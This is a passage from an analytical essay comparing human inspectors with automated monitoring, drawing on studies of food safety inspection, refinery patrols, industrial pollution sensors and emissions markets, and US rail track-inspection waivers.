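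Food safety inspectors have similar disagreements. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) randomly assigned half of the inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, to a peer review programme. One day a week for 16 weeks, each of them went out with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns running the inspection, scored the violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time, even though they were looking at identical conditions.

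Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that inspectors in the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review increased recorded violations by 17% to 19% and appeared to reduce differences between inspectors. The increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, according to Stanford Lawyer. King County has since made peer review standard practice.

This is strong evidence that many of the differences came from the inspectors, not the kitchens. It is weaker evidence that the inspectors became more accurate, since nobody had an independent list of what was wrong in each kitchen. Peer review would raise the count whether the reluctant inspectors had been overlooking violations or had seen them and decided, as Bill did in Chicago, that things weren't so bad. It did at least get inspectors to explain their interpretations to each other, and the county used their disagreements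 to write guidance on the difficult items. Some of their knowledge had evidently gone unwritten only because nobody had made them discuss it.

The same inspector can also judge differently at different times of day. Maria Ibáñez and Michael Toffel, then at Harvard, analysed 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 restaurants, grocers and schools in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018). Inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, reports The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, an inspector would cite about 12% fewer on her fifth visit than on her first. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations on visits that risked making them finish late.

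The study used ordinary records, and nobody assigned the visiting times at random. Still, the decline is hard to attribute to expert judgment, because an inspector knows as much about kitchens at five o'clock as she did at nine. A camera has the advantage of not getting tired, but an agency could also reduce the problem by planning shorter days or sending inspectors to the riskiest places first.

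Averaging many past inspections, as Boston's simpler ranking did, cancels out much of the variation between strict and lenient inspectors and between mornings and afternoons. It doesn't correct mistakes that most inspectors make, such as overlooking cracks.

### Experts and novices at a refinery

If unwritten knowledge improves inspection, experienced inspectors should inspect differently from beginners. *Comparative Behavioral Analysis of Expert and Novice Inspectors in Equipment Patrol Inspections* (Mitake, Kitamori and colleagues, 2026) compares three experts, with 15 to 37 years' experience, and three novices, with one or two years, at a Japanese oil refinery. The researchers filmed all six as they patrolled the plant, then asked them why they had checked some things and not others.

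The experts and novices all had the same list of essential equipment and the same map with a standard route, but the experts read more meters and looked at more parts of the machinery. They tended to explain their choices by how a device worked and how risky they thought it was, whereas the novices more often said that they had been told in training to check it. The experts also had their own ways of checking. The guidelines recommend checking compressors for unusual vibration or noise, but don't specify a method. At one compressor, which was about three metres tall, one expert put his hand on the machine, another listened because he couldn't reach a suitable spot, and the third preferred to listen anyway. None of the novices touched it, because they hadn't been taught to.

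Mitake and colleagues say their sample of three people per group is too small for firm statistical conclusions. They also counted the points each person checked rather than the faults each person found. An expert who checks more points may catch more faults, or may only be checking more parts that seldom fail.

Two of the novices inspected a pressure vessel that the experts skipped. The novices had been trained to inspect it but couldn't explain why it mattered. The experts reasoned that vessels have no moving parts and rarely break down. That is probably right for most vessels, but the refinery had installed this one only a few years earlier, and Mitake and colleagues suggest that the experts may not yet have recognised its importance. Experience with old equipment is a less reliable guide to new equipment, though experts may feel just as sure of it.

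The experts' routes also differed, mostly in an area that the official list didn't cover. Only one of them inspected a device far from the main group. None realised that his route was unusual, but together they covered the whole plant. Disagreement among inspectors is harmful when they are rating the same bridge, but differences in where they look can be useful. Making all three follow the best expert's route would increase consistency but lose some of the coverage. Replacing them with identical robots on a fixed route could have the same effect.

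### Why the experiments say little about novel failures

None of the researchers set out to learn whether inspectors notice novel failures, and in most of these studies the measures of success could not have shown it. Duflo and colleagues compared emissions with existing limits for particular pollutants. In Boston and King County, the researchers counted violations of the food code. If an inspector had noticed a danger that the code didn't mention, it would not have been counted, and she would have looked less efficient if investigating it left her time for one restaurant fewer.

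Novel failures are also hard to study because they are rare. If one visit in 10,000 involved a novel failure, Ho's 28,000 inspections would have included about three, far too few to compare two groups of inspectors, even if anyone had known what to count.

The bridge trial came closest, because the researchers controlled what the inspectors would see and could compare some of their answers with the real condition of the structure. But the inspectors knew to look for cracks and separating concrete, and still often missed them. This suggests that they may also miss unfamiliar problems, though it isn't conclusive, because a novel failure might be large and strange, and so easier to notice than a small crack.

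Researchers could test this more directly by planting harmless oddities at a site, choosing ones that neither the inspectors nor the machine's designers had thought of. One group would inspect in person while another worked from the instruments' output, and both would need permission to report anything that bothered them, even if the form had no place for it. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, since an inspector who found everything suspicious would catch every planted oddity.

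## Pollution sensors in operation

Officials at Gujarat's Pollution Control Board were better than chance at choosing which plants to inspect. The board has also tested sensors that could replace many of their visits. Researchers randomly chose which factories had to connect their sensors first, so the results are good evidence of what such sensors change. China and the United States provide evidence of how people behave when a monitor's readings can get them into trouble.

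### From the chimney to the regulator's screen

To measure a factory's dust and soot by hand, engineers draw gas out of the chimney, dry the particles in a laboratory and weigh them. The work is slow. Sudarshan (2023), in *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India*, reports that even the largest plants in the state of Maharashtra averaged well under one test a year. A plant can also run more cleanly than usual during the test.

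A continuous emissions monitoring system keeps a probe in the chimney. Some probes shine a laser through the smoke and measure how much light is lost. Nearly all the factories in Surat, the textile city where Gujarat held its trials, bought a cheaper kind, which measures the electric charge that passing particles induce. These devices cost about $2,800 to $4,200. A logger on site stores the readings in case the internet fails, and a computer sends them to the regulator's server. *Assessing Effectiveness of India's Industrial Emission Monitoring Systems* (Mallya, Kumar and Elango, 2024) reports that in India the readings go to both the state and the central pollution boards.

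Neither kind of probe weighs anything, so engineers have to calibrate it. They take about nine samples by hand with the boiler running at different loads, and fit a line:

*y* = *a* + *bx*

Here *x* is the current from the probe, *y* is the estimated concentration of particles, and *a* and *b* are the calibration factors for that device. As an invented example, suppose the probe reads 10 when the true concentration is 200 milligrams per cubic metre. If *a* is zero, *b* should be 20. If somebody enters 14 for *b*, the regulator sees 140, which is below India's usual limit of 150.

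Single readings are noisy, but Sudarshan reports that the errors disappeared in field tests as readings accumulated. The system can so estimate how many kilograms a plant emits in a month, and that total matters more for health than the concentration during one half-hour test. A filthy plant that runs a few days a year may do less harm than a cleaner one that never stops, and an inspector with a single sample can't tell which is worse.

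### What never passes the probe

Neither the Surat devices nor sampling by hand distinguishes between large and small particles. Nearly every plant in the city has a cyclone, a cheap device that spins dust out of the gas. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* that cyclones remove 60% to 90% of all particulate matter by weight but at most 40% of the finest particles, which get deepest into the lungs. A plant that starts running its cyclone properly could greatly lower its reading and still emit most of its fine dust.

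Dust from a cracked duct or an uncovered ash heap never passes the chimney probe. More than 60% of the Surat plants also have scrubbers, which produce dirty water. If a plant ran its scrubber all day and dumped the water into a ditch at night, its chimney readings would be excellent. An inspector who visited and walked around the back might see the ditch.

Monitors that measure a whole district's air have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide where to put them. According to Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022), the county that includes Indianapolis had five monitors for fine particles across 400 square miles, and none in the urban core. Some researchers suspect that state regulators have an incentive to keep monitors away from the most polluted places.

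### Taking the figures away from local officials

The strongest evidence that automatic monitoring can outperform people comes from China. Local governments reported their own pollution figures, and city leaders' evaluations had depended partly on environmental targets since 2005. The central government began automating the monitors in 2014. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city switched, in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*. The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association. Factories and weather would be unlikely to change abruptly on the day of the switch in so many places, so a jump in the figures would point to earlier under-reporting.

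Reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The estimate was positive in more than 70% of the cities, according to the American Economic Association, though statistically significant on its own in only 33 cities. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, presumably because they now knew how bad the air was.

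The officials could probably see the smog as well as anyone, but they had a reason to report less of it, so this was hardly a test of sensors against expert judgment. Gujarat had the same problem with private auditors, whom the factories hired and paid. Sudarshan describes how the auditors' tests showed widespread compliance while black smoke rose from hundreds of chimneys. In an earlier experiment, Duflo and colleagues made the audits more accurate without new instruments by having the regulator take over the hiring and payment. Automation is one way to stop people from falsifying figures, but an agency whose inspectors are already honest shouldn't expect a gain like China's.

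### Better data and no less smoke

The first Surat trial tested whether sensors reduce pollution when nothing else about the law changes. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) describes 373 plants, most of them randomly assigned to install sensors in different phases. It mainly compares 141 plants assigned to install them early with 139 assigned to install them last. By June 2019, 97% of the early plants still operating were sending data to the board, and none of the late ones were.

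The board used the data to choose which plants to target. Each week its software listed the five plants with the worst emissions and the five with the most missing data. A listed plant got a text message and an email. After two weeks in a row it got a letter, and after three a meeting. After four, inspectors visited and took a sample by hand, and only that sample could lead to a penalty.

Hand samples at the end of the trial showed no clear difference between the two groups. After adjusting for earlier pollution, the early plants averaged about 20 milligrams per cubic metre less than the late ones, but the margin of error was nearly three times as large as that difference. The average for all the plants was 185, still above the limit. The online appendix to *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2024) reports a second analysis, which used 796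 samples from the board's own inspections and again found almost no effect. The early plants' readings became steadier after the messages began, but the late plants sent no data to compare them with.

Surveyors also judged the smoke by eye. They stood 45 to 100 metres from each chimney and compared the smoke with a chart of greys every minute for half an hour. Their scores showed no improvement either. The scores also suggest that inspectors can judge particle levels only roughly from the look of smoke. Darker smoke tended to contain more particles, but the scores, even combined with information about the weather and the location, explained less than a fifth of the variation in hand samples. The sensors agreed with hand samples much more closely, which is expected because engineers calibrate them against such samples.

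The trial could have missed a small effect, because it was designed to detect a fall of about 20%. Also, 40% of the late plants had already installed a device, which may have made them more careful even though the board couldn't see the readings. The lack of penalties seems a more likely explanation. Duflo and colleagues had concluded from their inspection experiment that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In Surat, however, the board knew far more than before but still had to send someone with sampling equipment before it could punish a plant.

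### Charging for each kilogram

In 2019 the board gave the readings legal force for some plants. It required 318 large plants to have sensors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 of them to a market in pollution permits, and the other 156 stayed under the old rules. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of particulate matter. The board gave out 80% of the permits free and sold the rest, and plants could trade permits with each other. At the end of each period of four to six weeks, a plant lost twice the maximum permit price from its deposit for every kilogram its permits didn't cover.

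Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time and emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market also made a given reduction in pollution 11% cheaper, because plants that could cut emissions cheaply made more of the cuts. Since both groups had sensors, the trial shows what the board gained by using the data differently. The market combined several changes, including automatic fines and a cap that the board gradually tightened, so the gains can't all be attributed to the sensors. But inspectors who took one sample a year could not have measured how many kilograms the plants emitted.

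A plant could try to avoid paying by unplugging its sensor, so the rules replaced missing data with figures that became less favourable to the plant as the gaps grew. A plant that sent almost no data for a week had to hold permits for 8.08 kilograms an hour from each chimney, more than double what an average plant emitted in the baseline survey.

For their own comparison, the researchers needed fairer guesses about what plants emitted while their sensors weren't reporting, and the result depends somewhat on those guesses. If every plant emitted its usual amount during those gaps, the market reduced emissions by about 25%. If the market plants emitted at close to their worst levels and the others emitted their usual amount, the reduction was only about 10% and could have been due to chance. The second assumption is harsh, because the market plants had a stronger reason to keep their sensors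 running and did report more often. Other officials evidently find the results persuasive. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is setting up a second market in Ahmedabad and that Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

Many American air monitors run only one day in six, on dates that EPA publishes in advance. EPA once estimated that a station costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to find out what the air was like on the other five days.

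The satellite detected 1.6% fewer particles around these stations on the days they were running. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost vanished after a spell of clean air. There was no gap around stations that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a station closed. Few things other than the monitoring schedule repeat every six days, so the pattern is strong evidence that somebody was responding to the schedule.

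Local governments may have been partly responsible. Zou examined public warnings that ask people to drive less or otherwise reduce pollution. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, these warnings were 10% more likely on monitored days. The monitor correctly measures air that is cleaner than usual, so nobody has to falsify anything. Counties with many makers of wood products, a polluting industry that often has spare capacity, also tended to have large gaps, perhaps because those factories can easily postpone some work.

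The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar pattern. At some stations that ran one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on the days off. It was also about 4% higher when some daily stations were offline, and factories couldn't have predicted those outages from a calendar. The inspector general warned that local agencies could be switching monitors off when they expect bad air, but found no proof of bad intentions at any particular site. A wildfire that cut the power could also leave data missing when pollution was high. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) proposes testing for deliberate shutdowns by checking whether data go missing when the local government has forecast bad air and issued an alert.

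Among the stations with dirtier air on unmonitored days, 18% would have gone from meeting the national standard to failing it if those days had counted. EPA agreed to restrict access to the schedule and to screen stations regularly against other measurements. Running the monitors on random days would also work, but EPA had originally chosen a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative cost. Alison's restaurant visit was unpredictable without any technology, because she didn't tell the manager she was coming.

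### Who catches a false reading

In Surat, site visits revealed false readings from the sensors. The factories paid the firms that installed and calibrated their devices, and would have benefited from calibrations that understated their pollution. In 2017 the board noticed that the sensors consistently showed less pollution than it expected from earlier manual inspections. It audited the devices and arranged independent calibrations. Greenstone and colleagues report that the correct calibration factors were very different from the ones the plants had supplied, and that true emissions were much higher. They consider the devices to have been reliable since then.

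To discover this, the board needed old hand samples to compare with the new readings and people who could go and take more, but not an inspector with an exceptional sense of smell. If it had stopped all visits when the sensors arrived, it would still have had new readings from every plant, but after a few years it would have had no recent samples to check them against.

No one at a factory gate could have discovered the American pattern, because a difference of 1.6% every sixth day is far too small to see or smell. An economist who suspected that the published schedule might matter found it using satellite data. The researchers in China likewise uncovered the under-reporting from the figures alone.

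An accurate monitor can also give misleading readings if someone changes the air around it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of Chinese air monitoring, mentions concerns that local governments sprayed water near stations to improve the readings. In 2016 the central government gave control of data collection to outside operators, though they might also be open to local pressure. A person walking past would notice the spraying, but the monitor's data might suggest an ordinary clean day. A satellite could perhaps show that the air in the rest of the district was still dirty.

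### Deciding where to send people

Polluters can't reach satellites, but satellites are better at flagging suspected pollution than at confirming it or ruling it out. The one Zou used passed over once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measured squares ten kilometres across. Its data could reveal a pattern over 13 years but not which chimney was responsible. Other satellites measure methane and can clearly show a very large leak, but they can miss one that starts and stops between passes. Somebody still has to go to the site to find the faulty valve and close it.

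Surat's weekly list of the worst plants was a simple automated way of deciding where to send inspectors. A machine-learning model could use the same readings along with past penalties, complaints and satellite data. It would also have the selective labels problem if inspectors visited only the plants it selected. Plants with false calibrations would be misclassified as clean, so an agency would want to keep some visits for plants with good readings.

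Better targeting of inspections is of little use without inspectors to send. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes EPA's retreat from protecting air and water, and critics' fears of lasting harm to public health. An agency that does less enforcement may find sensors attractive as a cheap substitute, but the first Surat trial suggests that polluters won't respond much to readings that carry no penalty.

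### Which of the six contributions sensors took over

None of these studies counted what inspectors and sensors each missed at the same sites, so they can't show how many problems an agency would overlook by relying on either one alone. They do allow some judgments about the six things an inspector may supply.

Sensors improved most on inspectors' ability to perceive pollution. For the pollutants they measure, they are far better than a person looking at smoke, and they work at night. They also improve on an inspector's knowledge of what is normal for a site, but only for chimney emissions. They can help an agency choose where to look, but Surat's weekly list had no measurable effect on pollution.

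The market largely ended case-by-case interpretation of the rules. No officer had to decide whether a small excess mattered or whether the owner deserved sympathy, because the number of kilograms determined the fine. Plants complied more and polluted less, so Surat doesn't seem to have lost much by giving up this discretion. People still used judgment when they set the cap and when they lowered it after seeing how cheap the permits were.

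People still combined weak signs and noticed things that were on no list, but many of them did so at desks instead of at factories. Board staff in Surat and economists in America both started from a mismatch between two sets of measurements. That method can uncover a kind of cheating nobody had listed if the cheating leaves a trace in one set and not the other. Scrubber water in a ditch would not show up in the chimney readings or the satellite data, so somebody would have to see or smell it.

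## Automated inspection of railway track and buildings

Surat's factories had hardly any inspections before the sensors arrived, but American railways have long had to send an inspector along their main lines twice a week. A December 2025 letter from the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), or FRA, which regulates rail safety, lets any railway cut these visual inspections to one a week if it measures its track's geometry by machine at least once a month. The permission lasts five years.

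A union official quoted in *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025) pointed out that railways were already free to use as many automated inspection machines as they liked. The waiver lets them send human inspectors less often, so it directly tests what those visits were worth.

### What the machine measures

Track geometry is the position of the rails. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) defines its main components as gauge (the distance between the two rails), alignment (how straight they are), crosslevel (the difference in their heights) and profile (how level they are). The systems also measure warp, which is how much the crosslevel changes along the track. Railways mount optical and inertial sensors on a locomotive or railcar, often in an ordinary train with the equipment unattended.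 The rule the agency proposed in 2024 would require a reading at least every two feet, and repeated runs over the same spot would have to agree to within an eighth of an inch.

The sensors take their readings close to a heavily loaded wheel, while an inspector walking beside the track or driving slowly along it sees it without that load. This gives the sensors an advantage, because loose track can look sound until a train presses on it.

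FRA divides track into classes, each with its own speed limit, and allows faster trains on track with better geometry. Under the waiver, a geometry defect is a fault that would force the railway to lower the speed by at least one class. FRA calls a severe defect, one that would lower the speed by two or more classes, a multiclass drop defect.

The system doesn't inspect the ties (the crosswise beams that hold the rails), the fasteners that secure the rails to them, or the ballast, the crushed rock underneath. It also can't detect a tree growing towards the line or water washing away an embankment. Railways must already test the inside of the rails with other automatic equipment, and many also use ground-penetrating radar, laser scanning and cameras with machine-learning software. But the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress,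 said that nobody had yet proved that these newer instruments were as accurate or reliable as visual inspection, and that no combination of them could detect every defect in the safety rules. Cameras and software have improved a lot since 2023, but the waiver requires only the geometry measurements, and submitting other data is optional.

### Symptoms and causes

The railways reply that the machine doesn't need to detect a rotten tie. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, says in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* that track geometry is "the ultimate performance". If the ties and ballast fail to hold the rails in place, the rails move and the machine measures the movement. The association's *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* makes the same argument about spikes.

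This is a good argument for anything that decays slowly. Ballast that settles over a year will probably shift the rails measurably long before it derails a train. The argument is weaker when the cause is visible well before the symptom and the accident quickly follows the symptom. Fasteners can corrode for years while the rail stays in place, then give way under one train. If the track is measured monthly, the rails may move and the train derail between two measurements. An embankment that washes away overnight gives even less warning, though the waiver doesn't exempt railways from special inspections after storms and floods.

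How much a second weekly visit adds depends on the same timing. Suppose that a defect becomes visible ten days before it derails a train, and that an inspector has an even chance of noticing it each time she passes. If she comes twice a week, at equal intervals, she will pass two or three times in those ten days and have an 86% chance of noticing the defect. If she comes once a week, she will pass once or twice, and the chance falls to 61%. For a defect that is visible for two months, the chance is over 99% on either schedule. These numbers are invented, and they are probably too high because they treat each look as independent, when someone who didn't recognise a fault on Monday may well not recognise it on Thursday. Still, halving the visits probably matters mostly for faults that develop within a couple of weeks and are fairly hard to see.

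### How the railways got their waiver

In 2018 FRA began letting large railways test different mixes of automated and visual inspection. BNSF went furthest, and in 2021 it got a waiver for two of its routes. In 2022 FRA refused to add more routes, saying an advisory committee was still studying the question. A federal appeals court threw out that refusal. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) wrote that the earlier tests appeared to have been "an unqualified success" and that FRA had barely explained its decision. However, the court was judging FRA's reasoning, and it took much of its evidence from BNSF.

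The committee met 11 times and gave up in 2024 without reaching agreement. In October 2024, FRA proposed requiring geometry measurement three times a year, and described it as "not a substitute for visual track inspections". Fourteen months later, it allowed geometry measurement to replace some visual inspections. The railways had asked to reduce visual inspections to two a month.

The tests are weaker evidence for this than their number suggests. FRA's letter acknowledges that several of the railways, including CSX, which didn't try, never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during their tests. Those tests could show little about what a railway loses by cutting visual inspections, though they could show the benefit of adding automated inspection.

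BNSF did make cuts. Its rate of geometry defects on one route fell by 63% between a period in 2020 and three months of 2021, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. The improvement is large and probably real, since a railway that measures its track geometry more often can repair it sooner, but the figure doesn't measure the condition of the ties.

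### Two counts of the same track

The railways say manual inspections detected 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while automated inspection detected 4.54. According to The Hill, the higher figure comes from track that had both the machine and a reduced number of inspector visits. By contrast, the inspectors' union, BMWED, says that in the first month of reduced inspections on BNSF's southern territory, people found 2,560 defects and the machine found 157.

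The two figures can't be counts of the same thing. BNSF is applying the waiver to about 23,900 miles of track, so inspecting all of it once a week for a month means covering roughly 100,000 miles. At 0.01 defects of any kind per 100 miles, inspectors would find about ten over the whole territory in that month, but they found 2,560 in the southern part alone. The railways' figure must leave out nearly everything that inspectors report. It almost certainly counts only geometry defects, the kind BNSF said its technology was better at detecting.

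The records that the two railways submitted when they joined the waiver, as BMWED tallied them, separate the kinds of defect.

| Record | Found by people, all kinds | Found by people, geometry only | Found by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before the waiver | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | Not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | Not given | 90 |

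On BNSF's track, the machine found between four and five times as many geometry defects as people did. But people found ten times as many defects overall as the machine, because 98% of the defects they found were of other kinds. These figures support both the railways' claim that the machine is better at finding the defects it measures and the union's claim that inspectors mostly find defects it doesn't measure.

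The railways' comparison also exaggerates the gap on geometry if BNSF counted miles inspected instead of miles of track. Inspectors who pass eight or nine times for each run of the machine cover far more miles, and once someone has found and repaired a defect, later passes add to the miles without adding to the defects found. The union's comparison counts a loose bolt the same as a severe geometry defect, even though they may differ enormously in how likely they are to derail a train.

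BMWED is not always careful with its numbers either. It says that 74% of defects can be detected only by a human, which doesn't match the 98% in BNSF's record, though the two figures may count different things. Its June 2026 letter, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), gives the first month's total as about 3,573 human finds and 454 automated ones, while the figures on its website for the two railways add up to about 3,170 and 247. Both sets of figures show far more human finds than automated ones.

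It is harder to explain why, in BNSF's earlier record, people found at least 42 severe geometry defects and the machine found 10. Perhaps the inspectors found theirs on switches and crossovers, which the machine isn't required to cover. They may also have reached some defects between the machine's runs. Or the machine may have missed them, which would be serious because measuring geometry is supposed to be its strength. The underlying measurements might settle the question, but BMWED complains that neither railway submitted them.

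### What brings the second visit back

Under the waiver, if the machine finds more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 severe ones, the railway must return to two visits a week from the next inspection week until the rates come down. The railways had wanted a two-month grace period.

These thresholds cover only track geometry. A line where inspectors reported hundreds of rotten ties would keep its reduced schedule as long as the rails stayed in position. FRA would know about the ties, because railways must report visual inspection findings every month, by type and location. They must also report any derailment within 24 hours, however minor the damage, and FRA can pause or withdraw the waiver in response. But FRA staff must read the reports and decide to act, whereas a month of poor geometry results restores the second visit automatically.

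The thresholds also apply to averages over groups of lines, and each railway proposes its own groups. Union Pacific has divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, averaging about 220 miles each. With one test a month, a single severe defect puts a group that size over the limit. BNSF has only two groups. If the two are similar in size, each could have about a dozen severe defects and stay within the limit, even if all of them were on the same stretch. This difference in group size makes BMWED's report that three Union Pacific routes exceeded the severe-defect threshold in the first month less alarming than it sounds. It would also make a passing result for BNSF less reassuring.

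FRA also foresaw that a railway could pass inspection by lowering the speed limit just before the measuring train arrived and raising it again afterwards without repairing anything, because the definition of a defect depends on the speed limit. The letter forbids this. Zou found a similar pattern in air pollution, with cleaner air on monitored days, but here the railway also runs the monitor.

A qualified employee must also review the machine's data and may reject a reading as false, for instance where the rails divide at a switch and the gauge seems to jump. Someone must then verify each remaining defect on site. Once the employee has validated the data, the railway must act immediately on a severe defect and has 24 hours to protect trains from an ordinary one. FRA's 2024 proposal would have allowed one hour from when the machine passed over the defect.

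### The first months

Union Pacific and BNSF started in spring 2026, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, which favours the technology. BMWED estimates that the waiver covered nearly a third of the large railways' track by July.

The first reports showed that BNSF had left more than 1,000 miles untested by machine and Union Pacific more than 100, according to BMWED. Both railways also listed defects that people found after the machine had passed. The union takes this as evidence against the claim that machines detect trouble earlier. It would be evidence if those were geometry defects that were present when the machine passed, but many may have been split ties or loose bolts, which the machine does not report.

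Three trains derailed on Union Pacific's waiver territory in little more than a month. Whether that is a lot depends on how many usually derail there. If these lines had averaged two derailments over a similar period, three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time. If they had averaged one every two such periods, it would happen less than 2% of the time, which would be cause for concern. The waiver count includes derailments that did almost no damage, but ordinary accident statistics leave out many of these, so the two need to be compared with care. The comparison also needs to account for the cause of each derailment, because one caused by a broken wheel isn't evidence about track inspection.

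It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a derailment. Four trains derailed just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect there on August 2. But the railway told the Altoona Mirror that it hadn't reduced its visual inspections in the region and was using the machine only as a supplement (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, fewer visual inspections can't have caused those two derailments, which happened on track that was getting both kinds of inspection.

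National accident rates won't settle the matter soon. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as a record year for safety, and figures often get somewhat worse after a record year, whatever anyone does. FRA plans to review the waiver after its first year and consider cutting visits further. Meanwhile, Representative Dina Titus of Nevada wants to write the old schedule into law. Her *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* would require two visual inspections a week on main lines with moderate or higher speeds.

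FRA could have run a better experiment by choosing at random which lines went down to one visit, as the researchers in Gujarat did with their factories. Instead, the railways choose the lines, and their annual reports compare the track with its own earlier condition. The reports also depend on the inspectors whose visits have been halved to identify problems with the ties. If inspectors see fewer defects next year, the track may be in better condition, or they may have looked at it less. FRA could help find out which by sending its own inspectors and measuring cars to a random sample of lines.

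### What an inspector might notice on the second visit

The union also argues that inspectors' familiarity with their track helps them find defects. Its safety director, Roy Morrison, told the Associated Press that a man who is out on his line twice a week knows it thoroughly, and often "he'll spot a defect without even knowing what he's looking at yet". He gets out of the truck, says that something is wrong, and then takes measurements to find out what it is. Fire commanders gave Klein very similar accounts.

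BMWED's letter adds that inspectors consider the traffic, the recent weather, places that have given trouble before and how several small faults may act together. This covers two of the contributions listed in the first section, knowing what is normal for a site and combining weak signs. Both plausibly depend on how often the inspector visits. Someone who sees a line half as often will be comparing it with an older memory, though a week is not a long time to remember a piece of track.

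All this comes from a union defending its members' jobs, and nobody seems to have counted how often an inspector's uneasy feeling leads to a defect and how often it leads to nothing. Finding out would take little extra work. Inspectors already file a report on each defect, and could tick a box if they had stopped because something looked wrong before they knew what. They would also have to record the times they stopped and found nothing.

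Another complaint in the letter is that judgment is moving to the office. An inspector who finds several problems decides which are urgent. When a machine finds them, managers who haven't seen the track decide from a list which to deal with first. They may do this quite well, since they have an overview of the whole network.

Railways say that automated inspection would offset some of this by giving inspectors fewer routine trips and more time for switches and other equipment that they must check by hand. Norfolk Southern says that the things its machine couldn't measure improved for this reason during its 18-month trial. The company has as much at stake as the union, but its claim is believable, and it means that one unhurried visit a week could be worth more than two rushed ones. The benefit would disappear if the railway used the savings to employ fewer inspectors.

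Even at one visit a week, an inspector still passes along all the track instead of reviewing only what the system flags. FRA's monthly report has a category for extra inspections that the inspector decided to make. Inspectors would have many chances to notice a new kind of failure that grew over months.

### Missing screws in Toronto

None of this helps if the person looks straight at the fault and doesn't see it. On the morning of February 2, 2026, a GO Transit commuter train run by the public agency Metrolinx derailed at low speed as it left Toronto's Union Station, blocking platforms and disrupting travel for days. Screws holding the rail to its timber ties had "sheared under fatigue", according to CP24's *Metrolinx reveals preliminary findings of what caused last week's Union Station train* (2026).

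Its later report found that each plate at the site had two screws where the standard required four. On nine ties in a row, the screws were loose, missing or degraded, and the rail had shifted by about 3.5 centimetres. The report concluded that too much reliance on visual inspection may have contributed to the derailment (Loriggio, 2026, *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment*).

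Metrolinx's chief executive, Michael Lindsay, said that inspectors from the agency and the Toronto Terminals Railway had failed to note the missing screws in "numerous" inspections, according to Trains' *Missing track screws led to GO Transit derailment* (2026). An emergency inspection after the derailment found other poorly secured track around the station, Global News reports. So inspectors could find this kind of fault once they knew it had derailed a train.

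This is uncomfortable for the American union, which ranks fasteners high among the things that only people can check. The failure was not a new kind either. A written standard required four screws. Lindsay dated it to 2016, but according to Loriggio's summary of the report, it took effect in 2025. In either case, an inspector only needed to count the screws, which takes no special intuition.

The inspectors' experience may have made the fault harder to notice. If plates around the station had held two screws for years, two would have looked normal to someone who knew the track well. Bill in Chicago had a similar problem with buildings in poor neighbourhoods. A newcomer checking against the standard might have done better, and so might a camera with software that counts screws, which would check the thousandth plate the same way as the first.

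It is less certain that a geometry car would have prevented the derailment. American systems must repeat their measurements to within an eighth of an inch. The rail shifted 3.5 centimetres, more than ten times that, so a car passing after the shift would have detected it easily. If the rail moved gradually over several weeks, Rush's argument about symptoms would apply and a monthly run might have been enough. If most of the movement came when the last screws gave way under that morning's train, a car would have found very little to measure the day before.

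### Looking at a building through a camera

Building departments can replace a visit with a video call, in which the builder walks around with a phone while the inspector, at a desk, asks to see the wiring or the stairs. A drone can photograph a roof or the outside of a tower, and software can mark possible cracks in the pictures. The drone gets close to places that a person could reach only with a rope or scaffolding. Without one, the realistic alternative for a tall façade is often to inspect it from the pavement with binoculars. Someone else can also check the drone's pictures later.

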